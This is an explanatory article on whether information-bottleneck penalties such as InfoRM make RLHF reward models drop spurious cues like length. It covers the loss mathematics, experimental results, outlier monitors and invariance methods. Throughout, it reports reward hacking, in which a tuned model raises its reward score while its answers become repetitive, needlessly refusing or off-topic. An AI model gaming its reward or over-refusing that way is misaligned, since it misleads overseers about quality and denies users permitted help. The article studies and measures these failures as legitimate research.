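# Do Information Penalties in Reward Models Remove Spurious Cues or Rare Values?

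## How a reward model is trained and what an information penalty changes

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores written answers as a stand-in for human preference. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The developers then train a language model to write answers that score well. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became famous with the release of ChatGPT. It is now one stage in finishing a language model, alongside supervised training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions.

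Reward models often learn something other than what their developers intended. If people tend to choose the more detailed answer, and detailed answers tend to be long, a model can fit their choices fairly well by scoring length. Since 2024 some researchers have tried to prevent this with an information penalty, a term in the training loss that grows with how much the model's internal representation reveals about its input. They hope the penalty will make the model keep what matters to preference and drop the rest, without anyone having to list the misleading cues in advance. Sceptics worry that the model may still keep misleading cues that predict people's choices well, and that it may drop values that seldom decide a comparison.

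### From comparisons to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can respond to a user's questions. Next, they collect human comparisons and fit the reward model to them. Finally, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers.

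The reward model is usually a converted language model. It computes a vector, its final hidden state, from the prompt and the answer. This vector is the representation, and a small linear layer turns it into a single number, the score r.

The comparisons contain winners and losers but no scores, so training needs a rule that links the two. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns each item a positive strength p and sets the probability that a judge prefers item i to item j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). With p written as e^r, this becomes

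P(i preferred to j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The training loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice:

loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

If the two answers have equal scores, the model gives the choice a probability of one half and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by 2 points, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change it. Lambert notes that developers commonly go through the data just once because further passes can cause overfitting.

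In the reinforcement learning step, developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the best attainable result, in which the tuned model produces an answer with a probability proportional to the starting model's probability times e^(r/τ), where r is the reward model's score and τ is the strength of the drift penalty. The size of a score therefore matters as well as the ranking. With τ at 0.1, a feature that adds one point to the score multiplies an answer's odds by about 22,000, so a small error in the reward model can greatly change what the language model writes.

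### Reward hacking and the length cue

Reward hacking occurs when a trained model's reward score rises while its answers get worse by human judgement. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical course. Early in training, the score and answer quality rise together. Later, the language model exploits weaknesses in the reward model, so the score keeps rising while the answers become repetitive or overcautious.

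Length is the standard example of a spurious cue. Annotators often favour detail, and a reward model trained on their choices can learn to treat longer answers as better. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) classes detail as relevant to preference and length itself as irrelevant, as most people would.

Length bias has persisted despite several attempts to fix it, though its direction has changed. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics problems with three answers each: a correct one (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded, but none of the five did. The oldest was at chance when the correct answer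 was unpadded but picked the padded one at a high rate. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data against verbosity, favored shorter answers and could prefer a concise wrong answer to a long correct one.

Penalizing length alone can also cause other problems. Lamparth and colleagues subtracted a penalty for each token from the reward while tuning a small language model. The answers got shorter as intended, but the model began to express more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. In the runs without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change.

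A spurious cue is a feature that predicts preference labels in the training data but is not what makes an answer good. Lamparth and colleagues formally define a feature as spurious if the expected true reward does not vary with it when the prompt and every other listed feature are held fixed. Nobody observes the true reward, however. Many different reward functions fit the same set of comparisons, and collecting more comparisons does not remove the ambiguity, so preference data alone may not be enough to distinguish a spurious feature from a relevant one. Even if the true reward were known, their test might count length as relevant, because length also reflects real differences in content.

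### Labels, preferences and values

The preference label, the annotator's preference and the value of an answer are easily confused. The label records which answer the annotator marked, and the preference is for the answer that person actually favours. Value is whatever makes an answer good, whether or not the annotator noticed it. Suppose one answer to a question about a historical date is confident and wrong, while another is hesitant and right. An annotator who does not know the date prefers the confident answer and marks it. The label then accurately records a preference for the less valuable answer.

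The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns of this same case, and adds that annotators' judgments depend on their instructions, time pressure and cultural context, so two reasonable people may disagree. The Bradley–Terry model does not close the gap either. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, explains that the fitted score represents whatever the annotators were using on the answers they happened to see. Using the model does not require assuming that human values really are a single number. This matters for information penalties because their mathematics contains only the label, so "relevant information" in that literature means information that helps predict which answer an annotator marked.

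Labels that go against the general pattern can also come from rare values. A rare value is something people care about that decides only a small share of comparisons, because the situations where it matters are uncommon. Suppose one prompt in five hundred is about two medicines that are dangerous together. Nearly every annotator would choose the answer with the warning, but the other 499 comparisons have nothing to do with drug interactions.

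An annotator with a minority preference judges the same answers as everyone else but prefers a different one. For example, nine in ten annotators may like a reply to bad news that opens with sympathy, while the tenth finds the sympathy grating and wants practical advice. The tenth annotator would give the same verdict if asked again a week later. Label noise is a mistake, such as marking the right-hand answer when the annotator meant to mark the left-hand one, and the annotator would probably correct it if asked again.

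Pooled comparisons do not show whether minority labels come from dissent or error. If a tenth of annotators dissent, or if a tenth of all clicks are mistakes, the labels split nine to one, and the Bradley–Terry model fits the same score gap of ln 9, about 2.2 points. Telling the two apart requires more information, such as annotator identities or repeated questions. The rare value instead appears as near-unanimous labels on a small share of the prompts. Even without errors, pooling comparisons does not recover a neutral "human preference", according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). It produces one score that reflects how the developers sampled and combined the judgements.

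Researchers do mix these categories. Miao, Zhang and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 25% of the comparisons in one of their simulated datasets to imitate strong disagreement among annotators, but in the terms used here that is label noise. In real disagreement, the same people dissent on the same kinds of answer. The wrong labels lack this pattern, so a reward model's tolerance for them is weak evidence about how it treats a minority.

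### Entropy and mutual information

An information penalty needs a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable Y with outcome probabilities p it is H(Y) = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads three times in four has 0.81. Mutual information is the average drop in uncertainty about one variable on learning the other:

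I(S;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|S).

It is zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

Suppose every comparison pairs a long answer with a short one in random order, and annotators choose the longer answer three times in four. Let Y be whether the annotator chose the first answer, and let S be whether the first answer is the longer one. The uncertainty about Y is 1 bit without knowing S and 0.81 bits once S is known, so I(S;Y) is 0.19 bits.

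S also reveals something about the input X, the pair of texts. It is a yes-or-no fact about them with even odds, so I(X;S) is 1 bit. Of that bit, 0.19 helps to predict the label and the other 0.81 does not. The notation for the second part is I(X;S|Y), the information that S holds about the input beyond what the label accounts for. Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, gives the general rule, valid whenever a model computes S from the input without access to the label:

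I(X;S|Y) = I(X;S) − I(S;Y).

### From the bottleneck to a trainable loss

Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced the information bottleneck in 1999 as the problem of finding a representation that contains as little information as possible about the input while keeping a required amount about a target. In *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) explain that processing the input X cannot create information about the label Y, so for a representation S, I(S;Y) never exceeds I(X;Y). In practice, researchers use a weight β to trade compression of the input against prediction of the target. In Goldfeld and Polyanskiy's tutorial, β multiplies the prediction term, so a larger β means less compression, whereas in the work on reward models it means more.

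InfoRM, the method of Miao, Zhang and colleagues, was the first to bring the bottleneck to reward models. Its starting objective is to maximise

I(S;Y) − β·I(X;S|Y),

where S is the reward model's representation. The first term rewards information about the label. The second charges only for information that the label does not account for, which on paper is just what one would want. Nobody can compute either term for long texts, however, so Miao and colleagues replace the objective with a bound that a neural network can optimise.

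The first replacement uses I(X;S) instead of I(X;S|Y). By Fischer's rule, the new term is larger by exactly I(S;Y), so increasing the new objective raises a lower bound on the old one.

The next step makes the representation noisy. In an ordinary network, which maps each input to one fixed vector, I(X;S) is either infinite or a constant that no amount of training changes, as Goldfeld and Polyanskiy point out. A penalty on it would have nothing to act on. InfoRM's encoder therefore gives a mean μ and a spread σ for each dimension of the representation, and the model draws the actual value as

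s = μ(x) + σ(x)·ε,

with ε a random number from a standard Gaussian distribution (mean 0, spread 1). Each answer now corresponds to a small cloud of possible representations. If the clouds for two answers overlap heavily, the representation hardly tells those answers apart.

The bound on I(X;S) comes from *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016). Mutual information equals the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the cloud for one input and the mixture of the clouds for all inputs. KL divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another and is zero only if they coincide. The mixture is intractable, so Alemi and colleagues replace it with a fixed standard Gaussian. This can only raise the average, by the KL divergence between the true mixture and the Gaussian, so the result is an upper bound on the information kept.

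The prediction term needs a bound from below. Any rule for guessing the label from s gives one, since a guess can capture at most the information that is there. InfoRM uses the Bradley–Terry model as the rule. With g for the small network that turns a representation into a score, the loss to minimise for one comparison is

−ln σ(g(s_chosen) − g(s_rejected)) + β·[KL(chosen) + KL(rejected)],

where each KL term is the divergence of that answer's cloud from the standard Gaussian, and σ in front of the bracket is again the logistic function. The first part is the ordinary reward-model loss, computed on noisy representations. The second is the information penalty, and it falls on both answers. Miao and colleagues tried representations of 32, 64 and 128 dimensions and penalty weights of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and settled on 128 dimensions with β = 0.1.

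The starting objective does not penalise information that predicts the label, but the final loss penalises all the information the representation keeps. Fischer makes this criticism of the ordinary bottleneck, in which one term maximises the label-relevant information while the other minimises it. For example, a one-bit feature that predicts every label correctly adds no penalty under the starting objective, since I(X;S|Y) is zero, but adds at least β times one bit to the final loss.

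In terms of exact mutual information, this first replacement does little harm. Fischer's rule turns I(S;Y) − β·I(X;S) into

(1 − β)·I(S;Y) − β·I(X;S|Y),

and for any β below 1 that ranks representations just as the starting objective would with a weight of β/(1 − β). At β = 0.1 the effective weight is 0.111. So swapping the terms amounts to a slightly heavier penalty. The Gaussian bound is a cruder step, because its excess depends on how the network happens to lay out its clouds.

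### What one dimension costs

For a single dimension of the representation the divergence has a simple form:

cost = ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

The formula appears in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013) and follows from a more general result, which *KL Divergence Between Gaussians* (2026) derives step by step. It gives a value in nats, where one nat is 1.44 bits. The Bradley–Terry loss is also in nats, so the two parts of the InfoRM loss are directly comparable.

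| Mean μ | Spread σ | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 3.81 |

A dimension with mean 0 and spread 1 for every answer is pure noise, so it carries no information about the answer and adds no penalty. The penalty rises as the mean moves away from 0 and as the spread shrinks, and a network must change at least one of them to make a dimension informative. Scaling up the signal afterwards does not avoid the penalty, because g would scale up the noise too.

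If β is too high, the representation loses information the model needs for its task. When Alemi and colleagues trained a network to classify handwritten digits, its error rose sharply once β passed about 0.01. At that point the representation held less than log₂ 10 bits (about 3.3), too few to separate ten classes. The network did best at lower values of β, where the representation kept roughly 10 to 100 bits.

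In the length example, suppose the encoder has not collapsed and gives long answers a mean of +1 and short ones a mean of −1 in some dimension, with a spread of 0.5. The penalty is then 0.82 nats, or 1.18 bits, per answer before weighting by β. This is more than the one bit needed to distinguish long from short because the Gaussian bound is loose. At β = 0.1, the penalty for the two answers adds 0.16 nats to the loss. If nothing else in the representation predicts the label, knowing which answer is longer can lower the Bradley–Terry loss by at most 0.19 bits, or 0.13 nats, so using this dimension raises the total loss.

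A fainter version of the feature is worth keeping. With means of ±0.5 and a spread of 1, its penalty drops to 0.025, and it still lowers the Bradley–Terry loss by about 0.04. Under these invented numbers, the penalty blurs the length cue without deleting it. Deleting it requires a penalty weight above the square of the correlation between cue and label, which in this set-up is 0.5² = 0.25. Above that threshold, any version of the feature would add more in penalty than it takes off the loss. The calculation doesn't depend on the feature being length, so a feature that marked honest answers would be treated the same way if it were equally common and agreed with the label three times in four.

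## The case that compression filters out misleading cues

Many reward functions fit the same comparisons equally well, so a reward model may learn one that relies on length or on some quirk of the training answers. Miao and colleagues call this reward misgeneralization and treat it as a main cause of reward hacking. This misgeneralization does little damage until reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards answers unlike those in the training data.

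An information penalty favours dropping any feature that doesn't help predict the label, because using the feature adds to the loss without reducing it elsewhere. The argument also covers some features that do predict the label. Suppose annotators choose the more detailed answer 80% of the time, the more detailed answer is the longer one 85% of the time, and nothing else links length to their choices. Length then agrees with the label 71% of the time. But once the representation records which answer is more detailed, length adds to the penalty without improving the prediction. The model should therefore keep detail and drop length, even if nobody has identified length as a problem. This assumes that the model can recognise detail about as well as the annotators can. If it recognises detail poorly, length remains useful as a substitute.

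InfoRM's penalty weight is also large enough to matter. In the previous section's simplified calculation, a yes-or-no cue survives only if its squared correlation with the label exceeds β. At β = 0.1, the cue must agree with the label at least 66% of the time. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that the longer answer won 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of the time in three preference datasets, so length alone would fall below the threshold in all three.

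That calculation gives length its own dimension, but a network can also mix length into a dimension that carries a more useful feature. Suppose a content feature agrees with the label 75% of the time, and length, which varies independently of content, agrees 60% of the time. For a faint signal, each nat of information then lowers the prediction loss by 0.25 nats if the dimension carries only content and by 0.04 if it carries only length. The best mixture gives length two-fifths of the weight of content and lowers the loss by 0.29. At β = 0.1, the model therefore does best by keeping some length in the mixture, and the penalty adds noise to the mixture without removing length. In theory, then, the case for compression is good for cues that predict nothing or only duplicate a better feature, but much weaker for cues that influence annotators independently.

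### A simulation with a known preference

Checking whether a reward model has learned the right thing requires knowing what the human prefers. In the 2024 paper that introduced InfoRM, Miao and colleagues therefore ran a simulation in which a large reward model stood in for the human. They trained this 7-billion-parameter "gold" model on 20,000 comparisons from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset for studying RLHF. A 1.4-billion-parameter language model then wrote two answers to each prompt, and the gold model picked the better one. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 70 million, 410 million or 1.4 billion parameters, on those choices. In one version of the data, they flipped 25% of the labels. They then trained the language model against each proxy on another 20,000 prompts and used the gold model to track whether the answers were actually improving.

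With a standard proxy, the gold score eventually fell while the proxy's own score kept rising, and the flipped labels made this considerably worse. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising with or without the flipped labels. Adding the information penalty helped more than enlarging a standard proxy, and larger InfoRM proxies did better than smaller ones. When the reinforcement learning prompts came from Flan, a different collection of tasks, InfoRM's results held fairly steady while the standard proxy's deteriorated. A drift penalty also helped the standard proxy up to a weight of 0.001. Higher weights hurt the final gold score, and no weight matched InfoRM.

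This is good evidence that InfoRM resists reward hacking at a small scale, but weaker evidence that it filters out misleading cues. The gold model is an ordinary reward model, so if it scores long answers higher, then length is a true preference in this simulation, and a proxy that ignored length would match the gold model less well. The flipped labels are also random, so they don't favour any feature. A misleading cue biases labels consistently in one direction, which makes it much harder to average out.

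### Results with human comparisons

In the same paper, Miao and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on real preference data from Anthropic's public comparisons, one part of which concerns helpfulness and the other harmlessness. They used each reward model to tune a chatbot and asked GPT-4 which chatbot's answers were better, having it judge every pair twice with the order swapped. On helpfulness prompts, the chatbot tuned with InfoRM won 54.5% of comparisons against the one tuned with a standard reward model, tied 33.5% and lost 12.0%. The win/tie/loss percentages were 54.2/32.3/13.3 on harmlessness prompts and 45.1/31.4/23.5 on AlpacaFarm prompts, which were outside the training data. On a separate task of summarising Reddit posts, they were 70.4/17.9/11.6.

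Each rival was tested at its best settings, which makes these comparisons fairer than many in this literature. The closest rival was WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models. InfoRM beat it by 41.1% to 25.5% on helpful prompts but only by 30.3% to 29.2% on AlpacaFarm. Combining the two methods beat WARM alone by 37.9% to 21.1% on AlpacaFarm, so the penalty seems to contribute something that averaging does not.

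The 2025 extension covers four language models and more evaluation data. Miao and colleagues used equal numbers of helpful and harmless prompts during reinforcement learning. They also reprint the 2024 results, almost unchanged, as a "low hacking-risk" case with two helpful prompts for every harmless one, so that part is not a new replication. The table gives GPT-4's verdicts in the new runs as win/tie/loss percentages for InfoRM. The KL columns show a standard reward model with a drift penalty.

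| Language model | Standard, helpful | Standard, harmless | Standard + KL, helpful | Standard + KL, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 58.5/27.6/13.9 | 63.6/28.8/7.6 | 64.4/25.7/9.9 | 34.9/36.7/28.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 75.5/15.9/8.6 | 68.6/21.9/9.5 | 70.5/20.4/9.1 | 37.6/29.5/32.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.1/15.5/13.4 | 69.7/24.4/5.9 | 62.1/23.2/14.7 | 29.7/32.5/37.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 40.5/39.4/20.1 | 69.2/24.3/6.5 | 63.1/24.8/12.1 | 25.1/47.6/27.3 |

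InfoRM wins every comparison in the first two columns, often by a wide margin. But the standard runs in those columns had no drift penalty and got markedly worse late in training, which made them easier to beat. Developers normally use a drift penalty, so the last two columns are more informative. There, InfoRM still wins easily on helpful prompts, but on harmless prompts it is ahead with two of the language models and behind with the other two. The results on PKU-SafeRLHF, a separate set of safety prompts, follow the same pattern. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that some reward hacking remains on prompts of this kind.

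They also tested the reward models directly, by checking how often each ranks a pair of answers correctly. In the 2024 paper, the standard model and InfoRM were almost equally accurate on data like the training data, scoring 73.62% and 73.72% on helpful comparisons and 72.26% and 72.65% on harmless ones. InfoRM did better on unfamiliar data, scoring 66.63% against 65.38% on AlpacaEval and 46.87% against 40.63% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. This is the pattern to expect if the standard model had learned a cue that holds in the training data but fails elsewhere. Other ways of curbing overfitting could also produce it, and the general theoretical bound that the paper offers in support doesn't involve cues.

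The gains are smaller on stronger base models. On TruthfulQA, the 2025 extension reports the same 6.2-point gain for Llama2-7B, but 2.5 points for Mistral-7B, 1.4 for Llama3-8B and 0.6 for Qwen2.5-7B. On the original training distribution, InfoRM is 0.1 to 0.4 points less accurate than the standard model for Mistral and Qwen. RM-Bench is the most relevant of the four out-of-distribution benchmarks to the question of cues, because it tests whether a reward model detects subtle errors and is unaffected by differences in style. InfoRM's average gain on it was the smallest of the four, at 0.4 to 1.2 points depending on the base model. If the penalty worked mainly by removing stylistic cues, one would expect RM-Bench to show one of the larger gains.

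All these results depend on a tuned penalty. In the 2024 experiments, a penalty weight of β = 0.1 with 128 dimensions gave the highest GPT-4 win rate over the starting model on harmless prompts. In the extension, reward hacking returned late in training with weights below 0.1, but weights of 0.1 and above suppressed it. Miao and colleagues recommend 0.1 rather than a higher weight because further compression could remove information relevant to preference.

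### Hacked answers as outliers

The compressed representation can also help detect hacked answers. Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to mark an answer as hacked if it was severely repetitive, refused an ordinary request out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question. When they plotted the answers in InfoRM's representation, those written before reinforcement learning formed a cluster, and most of the hacked ones lay well outside it. The extension reports this pattern for all four language models on 15 datasets. In a standard reward model's representation, outlying answers were often not hacked.

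Two measures build on this finding. The Cluster Separation Index, from the 2024 paper, starts by grouping the tuned model's answers with a clustering algorithm. It takes the centre of each group, finds the nearest answer from before reinforcement learning and measures the distance between them. The index is the sum of these distances, each multiplied by the number of answers in the group:

CSI = Σ |C_i| · d_i.

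A group of 200 answers at distance 1 and a group of 50 at distance 10 would give an index of 700, with 500 of that from the smaller group. In a run with a standard reward model on helpful prompts, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high, while with InfoRM it remained much lower. Miao and colleagues suggest stopping training when the index changes by more than ten times its average change so far.

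The newer measure, the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability, doesn't need clusters. It describes the answers from before reinforcement learning by their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and gives each new answer with representation s the distance

D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)).

This measures distance relative to the usual spread in each direction, so a small shift in a direction where answers rarely vary can count for more than a large shift elsewhere. If the original answers follow a Gaussian distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, which can be used to calculate how unusual a distance is. In 128 dimensions, a typical answer lies at a distance of about 11.3, and only one in a hundred lies beyond about 13. The measure is the share of the tuned model's answers beyond such a cut-off. This share stayed low early in training, then rose sharply in runs that went wrong.

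Before calculating the measure, Miao and colleagues apply an extra mapping to the representations that makes hacked answers easier to tell apart, and they discard extreme samples so that the rest look more Gaussian. The measure therefore reflects this processing as well as the information penalty.

They also use the distance as a penalty during reinforcement learning. The language model then maximises

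r(x) − γ·D(x),

with γ = 0.1 in the best runs. They call this term IBL, for information bottleneck latent regularization. The usual drift penalty discourages the language model from changing the probabilities of individual words, whereas IBL lets it change its wording freely as long as the answers stay in the familiar region of the representation. Assuming among other things that the score is linear in the representation, they show that IBL is equivalent to a form of pessimism, in which each answer gets the lowest score still compatible with the preference data.

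IBL helped most on harmless prompts, where InfoRM had struggled. On these prompts, InfoRM with IBL beat InfoRM alone by 39.2% to 16.3% on Llama2-7B and by 43.6% to 17.9% on Llama3-8B. Adding IBL also put InfoRM ahead of the standard reward model with a drift penalty on all four language models, though only by 33.9% to 27.1% on Qwen2.5-7B. IBL added little on helpful prompts. On Llama2-7B, InfoRM with IBL won by 28.2% to 24.2%, and nearly half of the comparisons were tied. But by design, IBL penalises any unusual answer, including one that is unusual because it is better than anything the starting model wrote.

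The outlier results may be useful for monitoring, but they are weak evidence that compression filters out misleading cues. If repetitive or overcautious answers stand apart in the representation, then the representation has kept information that distinguishes them. Keeping it is reasonable, because people dislike repetition and needless refusals, and a reward model needs that information to score such answers lower. But evidence that the model kept relevant information doesn't show that it dropped irrelevant information, such as length.

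### Shorter answers as evidence

Miao and colleagues tracked average answer length during reinforcement learning on more than ten datasets. Models trained against InfoRM wrote much shorter answers than models trained against a standard reward model. The extension repeats the result for Llama2-7B on two datasets, and IBL shortens the answers further. Both papers present this as evidence that the penalty filters out information irrelevant to preference. They also use example answers to support the claim that models trained against InfoRM refuse fewer harmless requests.

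But answers can get shorter for other reasons. Singhal and colleagues trained a language model on WebGPT, a question-answering dataset with human labels, and its average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. They then kept the same reward model and changed only the reinforcement learning step. Rescaling the rewards cut the average to 128 tokens, and tripling the drift penalty cut it to 120. Training had become less effective at raising the score. With the heavier drift penalty, the total gain in reward fell from 0.82 to 0.20.

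They also measured how much of the gain came from length by sorting answers into bins of 20 tokens and comparing rewards before and after training within each bin. In the original run, answers of similar length improved by only 0.02, so almost the entire gain came from longer answers. With the heavier drift penalty, answers were nearly half as long, but those of similar length improved by only 0.03 out of a total gain of 0.20, so length still accounted for about 85% of the gain.

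InfoRM could be having a similar effect. The penalty shrinks the differences between representations and adds noise to them, so a language model may learn less from the resulting scores and stay closer to where it started. There is some evidence against this. InfoRM's chatbot clearly learned something, since it beat its own starting point by 57.0% to 16.0% on helpful prompts. And in Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT experiments, the runs with shorter answers did no better than the ordinary run, whereas InfoRM did much better than the standard run it was compared with. But that standard run had deteriorated through overtraining, and in such a case less training can itself be an improvement. When Miao and colleagues used their outlier measure to stop a standard run early, its answers improved substantially and beat those from a standard run with a drift penalty, even though the reward model had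 no information penalty.

Using GPT-4 as the judge also makes the results harder to interpret. Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only length, up to a target. Judges built on OpenAI models preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time on WebGPT, against 58% for a learned reward model. On a dataset of synthetic conversations, the figures were 64% and 63%. If GPT-4 also prefers longer answers, it should have favoured those of the standard runs, which makes InfoRM's wins somewhat more impressive. The count of hacked answers tends to favour InfoRM instead, because GPT-4 is instructed to mark severe redundancy as hacking and a shorter answer has less room to be redundant. Miao and colleagues also note in their 2024 paper that win rates judged by GPT-4 depend on how the prompt is written.

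A more convincing experiment would compare runs that had been equally well optimised. The published plots show length against training step, but two runs at the same step may have moved very different distances from the starting model. Plotting length against that distance would correct for this, and so would the comparison within bins of similar length. Having people judge a sample of the pairs would show whether GPT-4's preferences affect the result.

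Even then, the experiment would measure the language model's behaviour, which is only indirect evidence about the reward model. A direct test would vary an answer's length while holding its content fixed, and check whether the score changes. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has since come closer to this by measuring how InfoRM's score varies with length across existing answers.

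Even if a reward model's score doesn't depend on length, its representation may still contain length information that the final layers don't use. One could check by training a small network to predict an answer's length from InfoRM's representation, and another of the same kind to predict it from a standard model's. The test would have to compare equally detailed answers, since a network could otherwise predict length from the level of detail.

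The comparison also needs a version of InfoRM with the same 128 dimensions and β set to zero, since a narrow representation may lose information even without a penalty. Researchers could then raise β step by step and measure how well the representation predicts length and detail. If the penalty filters out misleading cues, the representation should lose information about length well before it loses information about detail. Losing both together would mean the penalty only removes information indiscriminately.

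## The case that cues must be named or exposed by invariance

InfoRM's loss contains no term for length or any other particular cue. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a basic weakness, arguing that compression in general "cannot guarantee the mitigation of inductive biases" because the objective does not explicitly constrain the biased attribute. The previous section's arithmetic for mixed features supports this argument.

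Researchers who share this view usually supplement the comparisons with other information. Some divide the data into environments, which exposes a cue if it predicts the label better in one than in another. Others name the cue and penalise the reward model for depending on it. A few recent papers claim that their methods need neither, but those methods require stronger assumptions.

### Comparing environments

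*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduces the idea with cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can classify them well by looking at the background, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. Suppose the photographs come from two countries, and cows stand on pasture in 80% of the pictures from one and 90% from the other. The link between cows and grass differs between the two collections, while the link between cows and their shape stays the same. Pooling the collections would hide this difference, but comparing them can expose the background as unreliable even if nobody had suspected it.

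Each collection is an environment. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for a representation Φ for which a single classifier w is the best possible in every environment at once:

minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), subject to w being a minimiser of R_e(·∘Φ) for every e,

where R_e is the average loss in environment e. A representation that includes the background breaks the constraint, because the best weight on grass differs between countries.

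Arjovsky and colleagues also give a small regression example in which X₁ influences Y and Y influences X₂. The variance of X₁ and of the noise in Y is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Predicting Y from X₁ alone gives a coefficient of exactly 1 in both. When X₂ is included, its coefficient is 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second, and the coefficient on X₁ drops to 0.09 and 0.05. Ordinary training would rely almost entirely on X₂ because it predicts Y so well, but IRM rejects X₂ because its coefficient differs between the environments.

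The constraint is hard to optimise, since it contains a separate minimisation for each environment. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes w at 1 and adds a penalty:

Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ·(dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ].

In a reward model, Φ can be the score itself. The derivative then shows whether scaling all the scores up or down would improve the fit in that environment.

Length is a candidate for this treatment, since its influence varied across the datasets that Singhal and colleagues measured. At the two extremes, the longer answer won 55.7% and 63.1% of the time. If these are treated as equally large environments and a reward model scores only length, the best reward gap between the longer and the shorter answer is 0.38 on the pooled data, but 0.23 in the first environment and 0.54 in the second. IRMv1 penalises this mismatch only slightly. The squared derivatives in its penalty add up to 0.0004,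 while using length lowers the total loss by 0.036, so λ has to exceed about 90 before the penalty outweighs the reduction in loss.

Even with a large λ, IRM helps only if the spurious correlations vary across environments while the relevant ones stay fixed. If the people in one dataset asked questions that needed fuller answers, length would track a real need that varies between datasets, and IRM would discard it. If annotators everywhere favoured length to the same degree, IRM would keep it. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of IRM in text classification, states the same requirement. The study meets it by constructing training sets in which the spurious correlations have different strengths, which is possible only if the cue is already known.

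### How many environments it takes

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out when IRM succeeds in a simple model of the data. The label y is +1 or −1. Some features are Gaussian with mean y·μ_c, where μ_c is the same in every environment. The others, called environmental features, are Gaussian with mean y·μ_e, where μ_e varies between environments. The observed input combines both kinds of features. The analysis assumes unlimited data from each environment.

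If the mixture is linear, IRM recovers the predictor that uses only the stable features when there are more environments than environmental dimensions. Otherwise, its solution relies on environmental features, and some predictor that uses only those features has a lower training loss than the stable one. The requirement for more environments than dimensions is hard to meet with preference data. Length, lists, bold type, emojis, flattery and a confident tone already make six dimensions, so a developer would need at least seven environments that differ in suitable ways.

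The non-linear case is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that nearly minimises the penalised loss and almost exactly matches the right predictor on the training environments. In a sufficiently different environment, it behaves like an ordinarily trained model on nearly every example, and its accuracy is close to zero if the correlations reverse there.

Arjovsky and colleagues' guarantee, also for the linear case, requires at least d − r + d/r environments, where d is the dimension of the input and r is the rank of the representation. With d = 128 and r = 64, that is 66 environments. They call the theorem pessimistic and report that two environments were often enough in their experiments. But Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found that IRMv1 can fail to find the invariance even in very simple problems modelled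 on the original examples. It can then do worse than ordinary training in new environments, and its results depend heavily on the particular sample.

### Invariance in preference learning

Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, brought this idea to RLHF. They apply it to the language model during reinforcement learning, however, and leave the reward model as it is. Nobody has to supply the groups. A classifier attached to the critic, the network that estimates how much reward an answer will earn, sorts answers into two groups so that their average returns differ as much as possible. The language model then maximises

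average return − β·Var(return of group 1, return of group 2),

where β here sets the weight on equality between groups. The two steps alternate throughout training. The method also adjusts the drift penalty by group, which gives the language model more freedom on the harder data.

This addresses reinforcement learning's tendency to collect easy rewards and neglect difficult prompts, but it does little about misleading cues. The returns come from the reward model's scores, so if the reward model overrates length on every prompt, the language model can equalise the two groups' returns by writing long answers in both.

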